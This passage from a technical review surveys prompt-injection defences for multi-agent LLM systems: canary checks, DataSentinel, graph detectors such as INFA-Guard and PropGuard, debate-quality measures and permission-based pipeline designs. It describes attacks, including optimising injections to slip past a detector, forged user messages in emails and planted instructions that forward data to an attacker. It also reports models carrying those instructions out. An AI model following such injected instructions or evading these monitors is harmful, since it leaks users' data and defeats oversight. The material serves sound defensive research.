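A leak canary sounds after the damage, whereas a known-answer check can examine a document before any working agent reads it. Its most developed version comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*. A detection model, separate from the agents doing the work, receives an instruction to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows. The document comes next. If g is the detection model, s the instruction, k the key and x the document, the rule is

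x is contaminated if k is not in g(s + x).

Language models tend to follow instructions wherever they find them, so a document that contains an instruction is likely to divert the detection model from its task. The method uses this weakness to detect injections, so nobody has to describe in advance what an attack looks like.

The key has to be secret, because an attacker who knew it could try to make the model print it anyway. Liu and colleagues used seven capital letters, which allow about 8 billion combinations.

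The plain form of the check uses an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues tested this version on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarising, with 100 clean texts for each. It wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of the clean texts, depending on the task. It missed up to 21% of texts contaminated by one of the strongest attacks.

An ordinary model is sometimes too good at staying on task. It repeats the key even though the document contains an injection, and the check misses the attack. DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be *more* easily diverted. The training alternates between an attacker's step and a defender's step. In the attacker's step, a program looks for a contaminated text c that maximises

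−L(k, g(s + c)) − α L(y, f(t + c)).

L measures how far a model's output is from a target. The working model is f, its normal instruction is t, and the attacker's desired output is y. The first term is high when the detection model still repeats the key, so the attack goes unnoticed. The second is high when the working model does what the attacker wants. The number α sets the balance between these aims.

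In the defender's step, training adjusts the detection model to minimise

−(average of L(k, g(s + c))) + β (average of L(k, g(s + x))),

where the first average covers the contaminated texts and the second covers clean ones. This makes the key less likely to appear after an attack and more likely to appear after a clean text, with β setting the balance. Three rounds of this were enough.

After training, the false positive rate was at most 1% on every task. The miss rate was zero or close to it for most of the 35,700 contaminated texts, and at most 7% for every existing attack. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the working model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

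The method is weak against attacks that leave the working model doing its normal job but lead it to a different answer, which matters for debates. DataSentinel missed up to 87% of such attacks when they were designed to evade it and both the real task and the injected one were to judge the sentiment of a text. These attacks need only misleading content, not a foreign instruction, so nothing diverts the detection model from its key. In the price example, an attacker who wants the debaters to choose "send" could fill the supplier's page with false but reassuring claims, and a known-answer check would probably pass that page.

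*WAInjectBench* (2025) ranked DataSentinel among the two best text detectors for agents that browse the web. DataSentinel did worse in later tests on other material. In *LongPIBench*, a benchmark by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), it wrongly flagged more than half of the clean long documents in each of four tasks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), it caught only 38% of attempts to extract a private prompt. An operator who wants to protect private instructions therefore still needs a leak canary.

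### Following a test injection through four stages

Leak and known-answer canaries each check one point. A tracking canary can show an injection's whole route, and Wang used it that way in *Kill-Chain Canaries*. The name comes from a military and security term for the sequence of steps that an attack has to complete. In Wang's two-agent relay, agent A writes the summary and agent B sends the report. The logger records whether the canary reaches each of four stages:

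| Stage | Where the canary appears |
|---|---|
| Exposed | In the text that agent A receives |
| Persisted | In what agent A writes to memory |
| Relayed | In what agent B reads from memory |
| Executed | In the report that agent B sends |

The latest version of the paper, from April 2026, covers 950 runs with five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. All five are older than today's leading models. Of the runs, 764 used ordinary text and 186 used the relay with a PDF.

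Only 508 of the 764 text runs were attacked, 428 without any defence and 80 with one. The other 256 were clean controls, although the paper's second version describes all 764 as attacked. Dividing the number of successful attacks by 764 would understate the success rate by about a third.

GPT-5-mini's results in the text relay show what the stages add. All 20 canaries reached agent A, 3 of them entered memory, and all 3 went on to execution. Dividing the number at each stage by the number at the stage before gives the pass rates:

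| Step | Canaries | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to persisted | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Persisted to relayed | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Relayed to executed | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The final success rate is the product of these rates, 0.15 × 1 × 1, or 15%. The final rate would also be 15% if every canary entered memory and agent B then refused 17 of 20 instructions, but an operator would need to fix different things in the two cases. GPT-5-mini stopped most injections while writing the summary, but nothing stopped the three that got through. There is no sign that agent B would have resisted if a different agent had written to that memory or an attacker had reached it by another route.

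The samples are small. The usual 95% interval for the true rate is 5% to 36% for 3 of 20, and 44% to 100% for 3 of 3. The first step is clearly a barrier, but the other two could be weaker or stronger than they look.

In the text relay with Claude, none of 40 canaries reached shared memory, though with 40 runs the true rate could still be as high as 9%. GPT-4o-mini passed the canary along without loss, and 53% of all text attacks on it succeeded.

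### Zeros with different causes

In the PDF relay, Wang put the same kind of test instruction into the document in two ways, labelled A and B here. Each row below is based on three runs, with the same model in both roles and no defence.

| Model | PDF | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
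| GPT-4o-mini | B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku | A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With document A, four of the five models have a final success rate of zero. The Claude models read the instruction but kept it out of memory. GPT-4o-mini stored it and read it back, but did not carry it out. GPT-5-mini never opened the PDF, and did not complete its ordinary task either. A table of final success rates would not distinguish GPT-5-mini, which never saw the instruction, from the three models that did. The paper's claim that every model was fully exposed is true of the text runs but not of the PDF runs.

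Wang also paired different models, using document A and again three runs for each pair:

| Agent A | Agent B | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Claude Haiku kept the canary out of memory when it wrote the summary, but carried out the instruction in two of three runs when another model had already stored it there. Wang interprets this to mean that the model filters what it writes more than what it reads. Two in three is consistent with a true rate between 21% and 94%, so the explanation needs a larger test.

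GPT-4o-mini as agent B executed none of the three instructions that another copy of GPT-4o-mini had stored, but all three that DeepSeek had stored, even though the canary reached it every time. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini rephrased it into something weaker. If so, the relayed stage shows that the marker arrived but gives little indication of how strong the instruction next to it was. The difference could also be chance. If three of the six runs were going to succeed regardless of which model stored the instruction, all three would fall in the DeepSeek group 1 time in 20.

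Some of the larger samples also need careful interpretation. Claude's main result is that no attack succeeded in 164 text runs. These runs cover four scenarios, and in one of them only 2 of 132 attacks succeeded across all the models, probably because the test attack was poorly designed, according to Wang. Resisting that attack is weak evidence of Claude's robustness. No attack succeeded against DeepSeek in 24 text runs in which the instruction came from memory, but in the PDF relay it followed the instruction from memory every time. Results for memory as a channel may therefore depend on how the instruction got there and what it looked like.

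The executed stage can also produce false positives. An agent might refuse the instruction and quote the canary while explaining why, and the logger would record a successful attack. Wang read 22 compromised text runs and found no such case, but the paper's results list 49 in total. Reading the other 27 would show whether this study has any false positives of this kind, and it would take little work because the string search has already identified those runs.

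### Stage tracking on newer models

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* is a larger and more recent test of the same idea that scores storage and execution separately. Its October 2026 version covers 29 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 410 runs, with at least 10 runs per model. The planted document contains an instruction to copy outgoing email to a specific address, and a model counts as having stored the instruction if the saved text includes that address. The address serves as a canary, with the advantage that the attack cannot succeed without it.

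Seven of the 29 models sent the email to the attacker in at least 9 of 10 runs, and 11 more did so at least once. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store an instruction to forward email, which agrees with Wang's results for Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 did store text naming the address, unlike the Haiku model in Wang's tests. A difference in the tasks may explain this, since the user here asks the agent to find and save compliance rules, and the planted document looks like one. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 leaked in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10.

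The same paper gives a good reason to check exposure first. In an early test of 21 models, the malicious document was missing from the collection the agents searched. That test found no problem, but a later one with the document in place did. A canary search at the exposed stage would have revealed the missing document immediately.

An injection can also skip a stage. When *Injection-Execution Dissociation* blocked agents from recalling stored facts, three models found the planted document again in the collection and carried out its instruction in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. In such a pipeline, a canary can appear at the executed stage without passing through memory, so multiplying the pass rates would give the wrong final rate. The logger has to cover every route the text can take to the last agent.

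Stages can also be scored without string matching. *MemSecBench* (2026) has a judge model decide whether the text an agent recalls still contains the core of a malicious rule, even if some details are missing. This can catch a reworded instruction, but it relies on the judge's interpretation.

The result at the last stage depends on what the test asks the agent to do, whichever method scores the stages. The three models that leaked the status email when asked to send it were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had leaked nothing in 40 runs each when the user asked only for a draft, but they sent almost no email of any kind in those runs. A tester should therefore check that the agent performs the relevant action in clean runs before counting a missing canary as a refusal.

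## The case for detectors that read messages and map who influences whom

An attack that works by persuasion can get past both a canary, which works only while its exact characters survive, and a round count, which records answers but not the reasons for them. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a debate among eight agents about the meaning of the "appeal to joy" fallacy. In the blind round, five honest agents gave the right answer, A, while three attackers argued for D. After one revision the vote was seven to one for D, and after two it was unanimous. The one agent that answered A after the first revision was an attacker, and it was still arguing that D might be the better reading.

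Counts from this debate would show quick convergence and no deadlock. They would also record the attacker's move from D to A as a flip to the right answer. A string search would find no canary, because the attackers planted arguments and the other agents restated them in their own words. To work out what happened, a monitor has to identify the arguments in the messages and which agents changed their answers after reading them.

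### From messages to a score for each agent

A graph detector treats the system as a network. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from each agent to every agent it sends messages to. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines a debate after every round.

A small embedding model turns each reply and message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every agent, INFA-Guard combines the vector of the latest reply, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds. An agent that reverses its position produces a large change.

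A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using the vectors of its neighbours and the messages between them. One layer covers direct neighbours, and a second adds agents two steps away. Finally, the network estimates the probability that each agent is an attack agent and the probability that it is an infected one.

An attack agent is one whose prompt, memory or tools the attacker has tampered with. An infected agent is one the attacker never touched, which answered properly in the blind round but later gives the answer the attacker wants. Earlier detectors mostly looked only for attack agents. To test whether this was enough, Zhou and colleagues let attack agents speak for one round, then guarded either against them alone or against infected agents as well. When they guarded against attack agents alone, the share of agents misbehaving by the third round was higher by 30% in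 tool attacks and by 11% in memory attacks.

The signs of infection change as a debate goes on. In the first round, no agent has had time to change its answer, while in later rounds an argument may have passed through several agents. INFA-Guard therefore uses separate branches of its neural network for earlier and later rounds, each with its own learned weights. The branches for later rounds have more layers, so they use information from more distant agents.

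The detector also assumes that an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour. During training, it pays a penalty for each agent equal to

P_inf × (1 − highest P_atk among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P_inf among neighbours)²,

where P_inf and P_atk are the probabilities of being infected and of being an attack agent. Suppose an agent's P_inf is 0.8. If its neighbours score no higher than 0.1 on either probability, the penalty is 0.52. If one of them has a P_atk of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.006. In use, a similar rule clears an isolated suspect that is far from any known attacker and whose score is not rising. Otherwise, the rule adds the most suspicious neighbour to the list.

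The last step is repair. G-Safeguard, a graph detector from 2025, cuts the links that carry messages from suspected agents. INFA-Guard keeps the links and replaces each attack agent with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. It also uses GPT-4o as a guard model to rewrite the replies of infected agents.

Copying works in these tests because all the agents do the same job. In the price example, only the reader agent fetches web pages, so replacing it with a copy of a debater would stop the work. Copying also would not help the debaters if all three had read the same poisoned record before their blind round, because no clean debater would be left to copy.

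### INFA-Guard's results

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the detector on simulated attacks. Some attackers argued for wrong answers to exam, arithmetic or everyday-knowledge questions. Others had false passages in their memory or malicious instructions in the output of their tools. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of agents that give a wrong or harmful answer, whereas elsewhere the term usually means the share of attacked runs in which an agent carries out the injected action. The table gives the paper's rate after three rounds for agents running GPT-4o-mini. Inspector is an additional agent that checks and corrects every message.

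| | No defence | G-Safeguard | Inspector | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 59.3% | 31.7% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| Exam questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 6.7% | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| Tool attacks | 67.5% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| Memory attacks | 38.3% | 18.0% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| Extra input tokens | 0% | 0% | 227.1% | 7.2% |
| Extra output tokens | 0% | 0% | 74.9% | 9.3% |

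INFA-Guard matched or beat the other defences against every type of attack, while using few extra tokens. It also worked without retraining in groups of 20 and 50 agents, holding the share of bad answers to about 9%, compared with 20.9% and 17.3% without a defence. It did not always do best when the agents ran a different model. With Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe, which limits the data each agent can reach, reduced tool attacks to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

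These figures measure detection and repair together. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many attackers the detector found or how many honest agents it flagged. The repair prompt includes the instruction "Give the correct answer" and goes to GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects. The measure counts any wrong answer, so GPT-4o can lower it by solving the question, even if the attack did not cause the agent's mistake. Removing the repair method hurt performance more than removing any other component.

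Measuring how often a detector accuses honest agents would be especially useful in debates. The simulated attackers argue for an answer that the others at first reject, and so does an honest debater who notices something the others missed. In the price example, the debater who answers "hold" because a figure cannot be right might look like an attacker. INFA-Guard would then replace the one agent that had found the problem with a copy of an agent that had not. Running the detector on debates with no attacker would show how often this happens, but neither the INFA-Guard paper nor the PropGuard paper reports such a test.

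### Following the trail back to its source

PropGuard tries to separate the source of an attack from its victims. It gives each agent one node per round, so eight agents and three rounds make 24 nodes. Edges connect an agent to itself in the next round and to the agents that used its message.

PropGuard uses a graph network to read the replies and give every node a risk score. An inspector, the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, starts from the three highest-scoring nodes. It reads the replies, incoming messages, memory and tool outputs around each one, and at every step it either adds a neighbouring node to a suspicious set or stops. GPT-4o-mini then classifies each node in the set as harmful or harmless, and labels any harm as coming from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats a harmful node as a source if no other harmful node leads to it. It repairs the sources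 and reruns every later step they could have affected.

Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks whose true path they knew. The reward rose with the overlap between the suspicious set and the true path, and fell slightly with each extra node in the set. Training took about ten hours on eight H100 processors. They trained the inspector only on randomly connected groups of agents, but the defence also worked well on chains, trees and stars.

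In the blind round of the fallacy debate, the attackers had risk scores of 1.00 and the honest agents had scores of zero. As the honest agents switched to D, their scores rose to between 0.62 and 0.93. The inspector started from the three attackers, and PropGuard named all three as sources and no other agents. It repaired only 3 of the 24 nodes, but the attackers' messages had reached every agent, so it also had to rerun all 16 replies from the two later rounds.

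PropGuard did less well in a second case, where the agents debated whether light fixtures are a fixed asset and three of them had false accounting passages in their memory. Three honest agents got the highest risk scores, though two of them were still giving the right answer. Starting from those agents, the inspector reached all three attackers, but by then it had marked 20 of the 24 nodes as suspicious. GPT-4o-mini cleared four of them. Only 13 nodes in the debate had given the wrong answer, so at least 3 of the remaining 16 were wrongly suspected. PropGuard named an honest agent as a source alongside the three attackers. This mistake did little harm because PropGuard only regenerated that agent's reply and the debate still ended with the right answer, but it would matter more to an operator who suspends accused agents.

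The next table, from Yan and colleagues, uses the same measure as the previous one, again with GPT-4o-mini agents in random layouts. Qwen3Guard is a safety model that judges text without tracing how it spread.

| | No defence | Qwen3Guard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 44.7% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Exam questions | 44.3% | 22.0% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 26.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
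| Tool attacks | 48.3% | 19.7% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Memory attacks | 45.7% | 22.0% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard did best in every row. Much of its advantage comes from reading more than the replies. Without the memory, tool outputs and incoming messages, the share for tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 23.0%. INFA-Guard did worse here than in its own paper on all four types of attack that both papers tested. The largest gap was in tool attacks, at 17.7% here and 2.1% in its own paper, even though the attacks in this test did less damage to an undefended system than those in INFA-Guard's paper. Qwen3Guard beat INFA-Guard in two of the five rows, so mapping influence does not guarantee better results than reading each text separately.

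Yan and colleagues plot how well PropGuard finds the true sources and describe its recall as high, but they give no false alarm rate. They call the added running time moderate. In the main tests, the defence starts only after all three rounds have finished, so an operator would have to hold back the result until the defence had run.

GPT-4o-mini is also told that a clean memory holds only the question, and that an agent with additional passages has probably been poisoned. This is true in the simulation but would not be in a real system. In the price example, every debater's memory contains a summary of a web page, so the same rule would mark all of them as probably poisoned every day.

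An attacker could also use a planted passage to tell the inspector that a node is harmless, or to tell the repair model to keep the instruction. A network that works on vectors doesn't follow instructions, but an attacker could still look for wording that lowers its score. Neither paper tests attacks on the guard itself. PropGuard's inspector is also biased toward flagging nodes, because its prompt says that missing a compromised node is worse than including an innocent one.

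### Ordinary faults

Most failures in real systems probably involve no attacker, so an operator would want a detector that also catches flawed plans and wrong tool calls. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graph methods carry over to such faults. It adapted G-Safeguard and another graph detector, GUARDIAN, to score whole runs, using steps instead of agents as nodes. The adaptations are simplified, and the benchmark does not include INFA-Guard or PropGuard, so the results are stronger evidence about the general approach than about any of these systems.

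For ordinary faults, the graph added little beyond what simple counts provided. On 376 software-repair runs, the adapted G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.814 for a simpler model with hand-built features and 0.824 for a curve fitted to run size alone. Failed runs here tended to be shorter, so a detector could do well just by responding to length. GUARDIAN scored 0.767, and a standard outlier detector using simple counts scored 0.765. On 660 customer-service runs, where size was a poor guide to failure, no detector exceeded 0.665.

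Reading the text was more useful for finding where a run went wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave language models the records of 126 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 picked the right step 45% of the time, compared with 21% for the best method that used no language model and 12% for random guessing. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. An engineer could use these answers to decide where to look first, but an automatic repair system that relied on them would change the wrong step about half the time.

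*CatchBench* also shows how easily simulated data can inflate a detector's score. One of its tasks is to find tools that an agent has permission to use but does not need. In the configurations taken from InjecAgent, the collection that INFA-Guard and PropGuard use for tool attacks, the needed tool always comes first. A rule that flags every tool after the first therefore gets a perfect score without reading any names or permissions. This flaw affects a different task and does not invalidate the two detectors' results, but it is a good reason to test them on attacks that someone else built.

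*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector only on normal runs, without simulated attacks. The detector turns each run into a graph, encodes the meaning of the steps and the links between them, and measures the distance to the nearest of several typical patterns. It raises an alarm if that distance is greater than for almost all the training runs. Zhang and colleagues report high recall on attacks and ordinary failures, with a false positive rate below 1%.

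Detecting stalled deliberation as well as attacks also raises precision, because more runs then contain something the detector should flag. If a detector with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate looked only for attacks, and 1 run in 1,000 was attacked, about 15% of its alarms would be correct. If it looked for both problems, and 1 run in 20 had at least one of them, about 90% would be correct. Both calculations assume that new normal runs resemble those in training. A company that adds a tool or rewrites a prompt may get many false alarms until it retrains the detector.

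### Measuring how a debate unfolds

A debate can fail because the agents give way to one another, even with no attacker and no faulty step. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of the debate process: engagement, responsiveness, influence asymmetry and balance. A fifth measure, stability, describes only the outcome.

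Each agent states its position in every round, either as a choice among options or on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A judge model reads each message in context and gives its reasoning a quality score q between 0 and 1. For A agents and T rounds, including the blind round,

engagement = (sum of q × size of each change in position) / (A(T − 1)).

When agents choose among options, every flip counts as a change of size 1. In the earlier debate, the three debaters began with "hold", "send" and "send". Debater 2 moved to "warn" in the first revision, and Debaters 1 and 2 both moved to "send" in the second. That makes three flips out of six opportunities. If the judge gave all three a quality of 0.8, engagement would be 0.4. If it gave the first 0.8 but the last two only 0.2, because the agents had just conformed, engagement would fall to 0.2, even though the number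 of flips would still be three.

*Responsiveness* measures how often agents move towards the positions that the others held in the previous round, and again takes into account the quality of the reasoning. The last two flips count as responsive, but the move to "warn" does not because no other debater held that position.

*Influence asymmetry* measures whether one agent is behind most of the changes. An agent earns credit, weighted by q, whenever another agent adopts its previous answer. If pₐ is agent a's share of all the credit,

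asymmetry = 1 − H/ln A, where H = −(sum of pₐ ln pₐ).

H is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when all agents have equal influence. Asymmetry is 0 in that case and 1 when a single agent has all the influence. In the example, only Debater 3 held "send" before the last revision, so it gets the credit for both moves and asymmetry is 1.

*Balance* is high when agents converge gradually, and low when they converge all at once or swing back and forth:

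balance = (1 − C_max/C_total) × (1 − V/(T − 2)).

C_max is the largest fall in disagreement in one round, C_total is the fall over the whole debate, and V is the number of times disagreement switches between rising and falling. Disagreement in the example rises and then collapses, so V is 1 and balance is 0. The formula is undefined for a debate that ends after a single revision, because T − 2 is then zero. An operator might most want to check these debates for premature agreement.

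*Stability* is the share of agents that could not do better by changing only their own final answer. With fixed options, an agent meets this condition if its answer has at least as much support among the other agents as any alternative. The example therefore scores 1, the maximum, as would any unanimous debate, even if every agent had capitulated.

Pitre and colleagues compared the measures with human judgement on simulated debates about city planning and politics. For each topic, they showed people 60 pairs of transcripts and asked which debate had the better deliberation. Three people judged each pair. The combined process measures agreed with the majority in 70% to 75% of pairs, depending on the topic and model. Agreement was lower for a judge model's overall score (56% to 63%), whether the agents reached consensus (51% to 57%), and the number of rounds (49% to 55%, which is close to guessing).

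With 60 pairs, a 75% result is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 84%. The comparison also favours the new measures, because the instructions told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence. The agreement shows that the formulas capture roughly what people mean by those words, but not whether debates with these qualities reach better decisions.

Pitre and colleagues compared process measures with answer correctness in debates on 100 exam questions. The average of the process measures had a rank correlation with correct answers of 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for the number of rounds. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. The debates used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Qwen model, all well behind current models.

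The measures depend heavily on the quality score. An agent that capitulates moves towards the group just as a persuaded one does, and only the judge's assessment of the agent's reasons distinguishes the two. A judge that rewards fluent but weak reasons would count capitulation as healthy engagement, much as Morandi's consensus judge gave high scores to agents that had settled on a wrong answer. When Pitre and colleagues told agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% but responsiveness by only 31%.

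High asymmetry can also be harmless. If Debater 3 was right about the price and explained why, the others should have followed, and the score would still be 1. Pitre and colleagues accept that uneven influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer, and they gave their agents different roles partly to avoid this. Even so, accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures. An operator could use unusual scores to choose which transcripts to read, but should not tune the agents to maximise the score.

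## The case for designing pipelines that rely less on detection

Every detector described so far misses some attacks, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one miss. David C therefore advises developers to put more effort into ordinary code that limits what a system can do, and less into keeping malicious text away from the model. Under one rule in the post, a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party, so a model reading a stranger's web page would have no access to the company's email.

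OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker now and then, so a separate system caps the refund amount. An attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that does harm in the wrong context). In the price example, the source is the supplier's page, which the company can't make safe, and the sink is the email tool, which it can restrict.

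### Why some attacks may be unavoidable

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, such as who may send it, who may receive it and on what authority. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious instruction for a filter to find, but the agent should pay only if the approval is real.

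The proof compares a situation where the action is appropriate with one where an attacker has faked the same appearances and the action is wrong. If everything the agent can observe is identical, including the results of any checks, it must act with the same probability p in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the information it needs is missing.

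The proof is valid, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and note that further verification, such as confirming the approval with the head of department, can remove the ambiguity. In their abstract, they go further than the theorem by claiming that an adversary can "always" construct a suitable context. The theorem also doesn't imply that half of all attacks succeed. An agent with p = 0 stops every attack but also blocks legitimate approvals. If the company decides that a price note should never go to an unlisted address, there is no legitimate request to block and the dilemma disappears, but it remains for systems that have to accept new approvals from outside.

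Such claims were hard to detect in the paper's experiments, which tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on 8,400 emails in pairs that differed by one clause. The clause claimed either that the assistant already had authority to reply or only that an automatic reply would be fine. The AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test was deliberately hard, because the paired emails shared their vocabulary and the classifiers had no information about what the user had authorised.

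In another experiment, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote its emails to get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that the user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It usually did this by forging an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the email. Software that tracked where the text came from could have exposed the forgery, so this result is better evidence for recording origins than for the claim that such attacks are unavoidable.

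Two other impossibility proofs concern the model and its filters. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) rules out perfect prevention in models that process instructions and data through the same internal representations without an enforced separation. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Neither proof rules out a program that blocks email to unlisted addresses.

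### Six agents, 14 routes and four measures

Paul and Nandy tested how well a combination of such limits and filters works. In their financial pipeline, an orchestrator assigns tasks and combines the results. Five other agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls some of the content that the agents process, but not the agents themselves. An attack succeeds if the target agent does something outside its permitted scope.

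| Where the attack enters | Routes and success rates without the four measures |
|---|---|
| User input | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions (22%), imitating a system message (18%), replacing the task (16%) |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents (48%), replies from outside services (44%), altered data formats (38%), tool descriptions (42%) |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's reply (36%), long messages that crowd out the receiver's instructions (28%), imitation of system messages (34%), requests outside the normal chain of delegation (26%) |
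| The orchestrator's coordination | Tasks sent to the wrong agent (32%), corrupted combination of results (28%), preventing the workflow from ending (24%) |

The first measure attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents, and receivers set aside unsigned messages. The second cleans messages at agent boundaries by checking their format and length and using a small classifier to look for instructions. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires, through settings that no prompt can change. The fourth uses a separate monitoring agent to compare message traffic with a map of permitted routes and flag unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences.

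The next table gives the success rate with each measure alone and with all four. The last column averages the category rates, weighted by the number of routes.

| Measure | User input | Tool outputs | Messages | Coordination | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signatures and origins | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
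| Access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy give an overall rate of 4.2% with all four measures, but their category rates average 3.2%. Some of the rates also don't fit the stated number of attempts. For example, 1.2% of 200 attempts (50 on each of four message routes) would be 2.4 successful attacks. The improvement is large whether the overall rate is 4.2% or 3.2%, but the decimals are hard to trust.

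No single measure works nearly as well as the combination. Role limits stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but the overall attack success rate fell only to 26.1%, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with the tools an agent is allowed to use.

The effect of signatures is harder to explain. A signature stops an outsider from inserting a message in an agent's name. But when an injection deceives an agent, the agent writes the harmful message itself, and the system signs it as genuine. Paul and Nandy credit signatures with blocking three of the four message routes, but not the one that crowds out the receiver's instructions. If that route had stayed at 28% and the other three had fallen to zero, the average would have been 7%, not 2.8%.

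The test also provides little evidence about a determined attacker, because Paul and Nandy refined their attack texts to get past the agents' prompts but then kept them fixed when testing the four measures. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. Many of the 50 texts per route are variations on shared templates, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent trials. With hundreds of agents, the map of permitted routes might have to be approximate. The measures added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, but Paul and Nandy do not report how many ordinary tasks the protected system still completed.

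### A record of origin compared with a canary

Software attaches a record of origin to every message, whereas a canary marks one piece of text. In Paul and Nandy's system, the record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task, and every earlier contributor. It still lists the supplier's page as a source even if the reader agent's rewording removes a canary.

Every price note comes from a web page, so a record of each note's source does not distinguish poisoned notes from clean ones. The record is therefore a poor way to detect injections, but the pipeline can use it to enforce a rule, such as that no text from the web may determine who receives an email.

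Software can try to trace a message's origins by comparing its wording with earlier texts. *AGATE* (2026) identifies rewritten values and legitimate reuse of content as problems for such checks, so they share some of the canary's weakness. It is safer to tag each output with a list of every input the model read. Plain text labels naming the sender, like those in the Prompt Infection study, are a looser version that depends on the receiving model using them.

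Records also have to carry over from one agent to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. In CaMeL, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from.

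Peters-Gill and colleagues applied this protection separately to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to the attacker.

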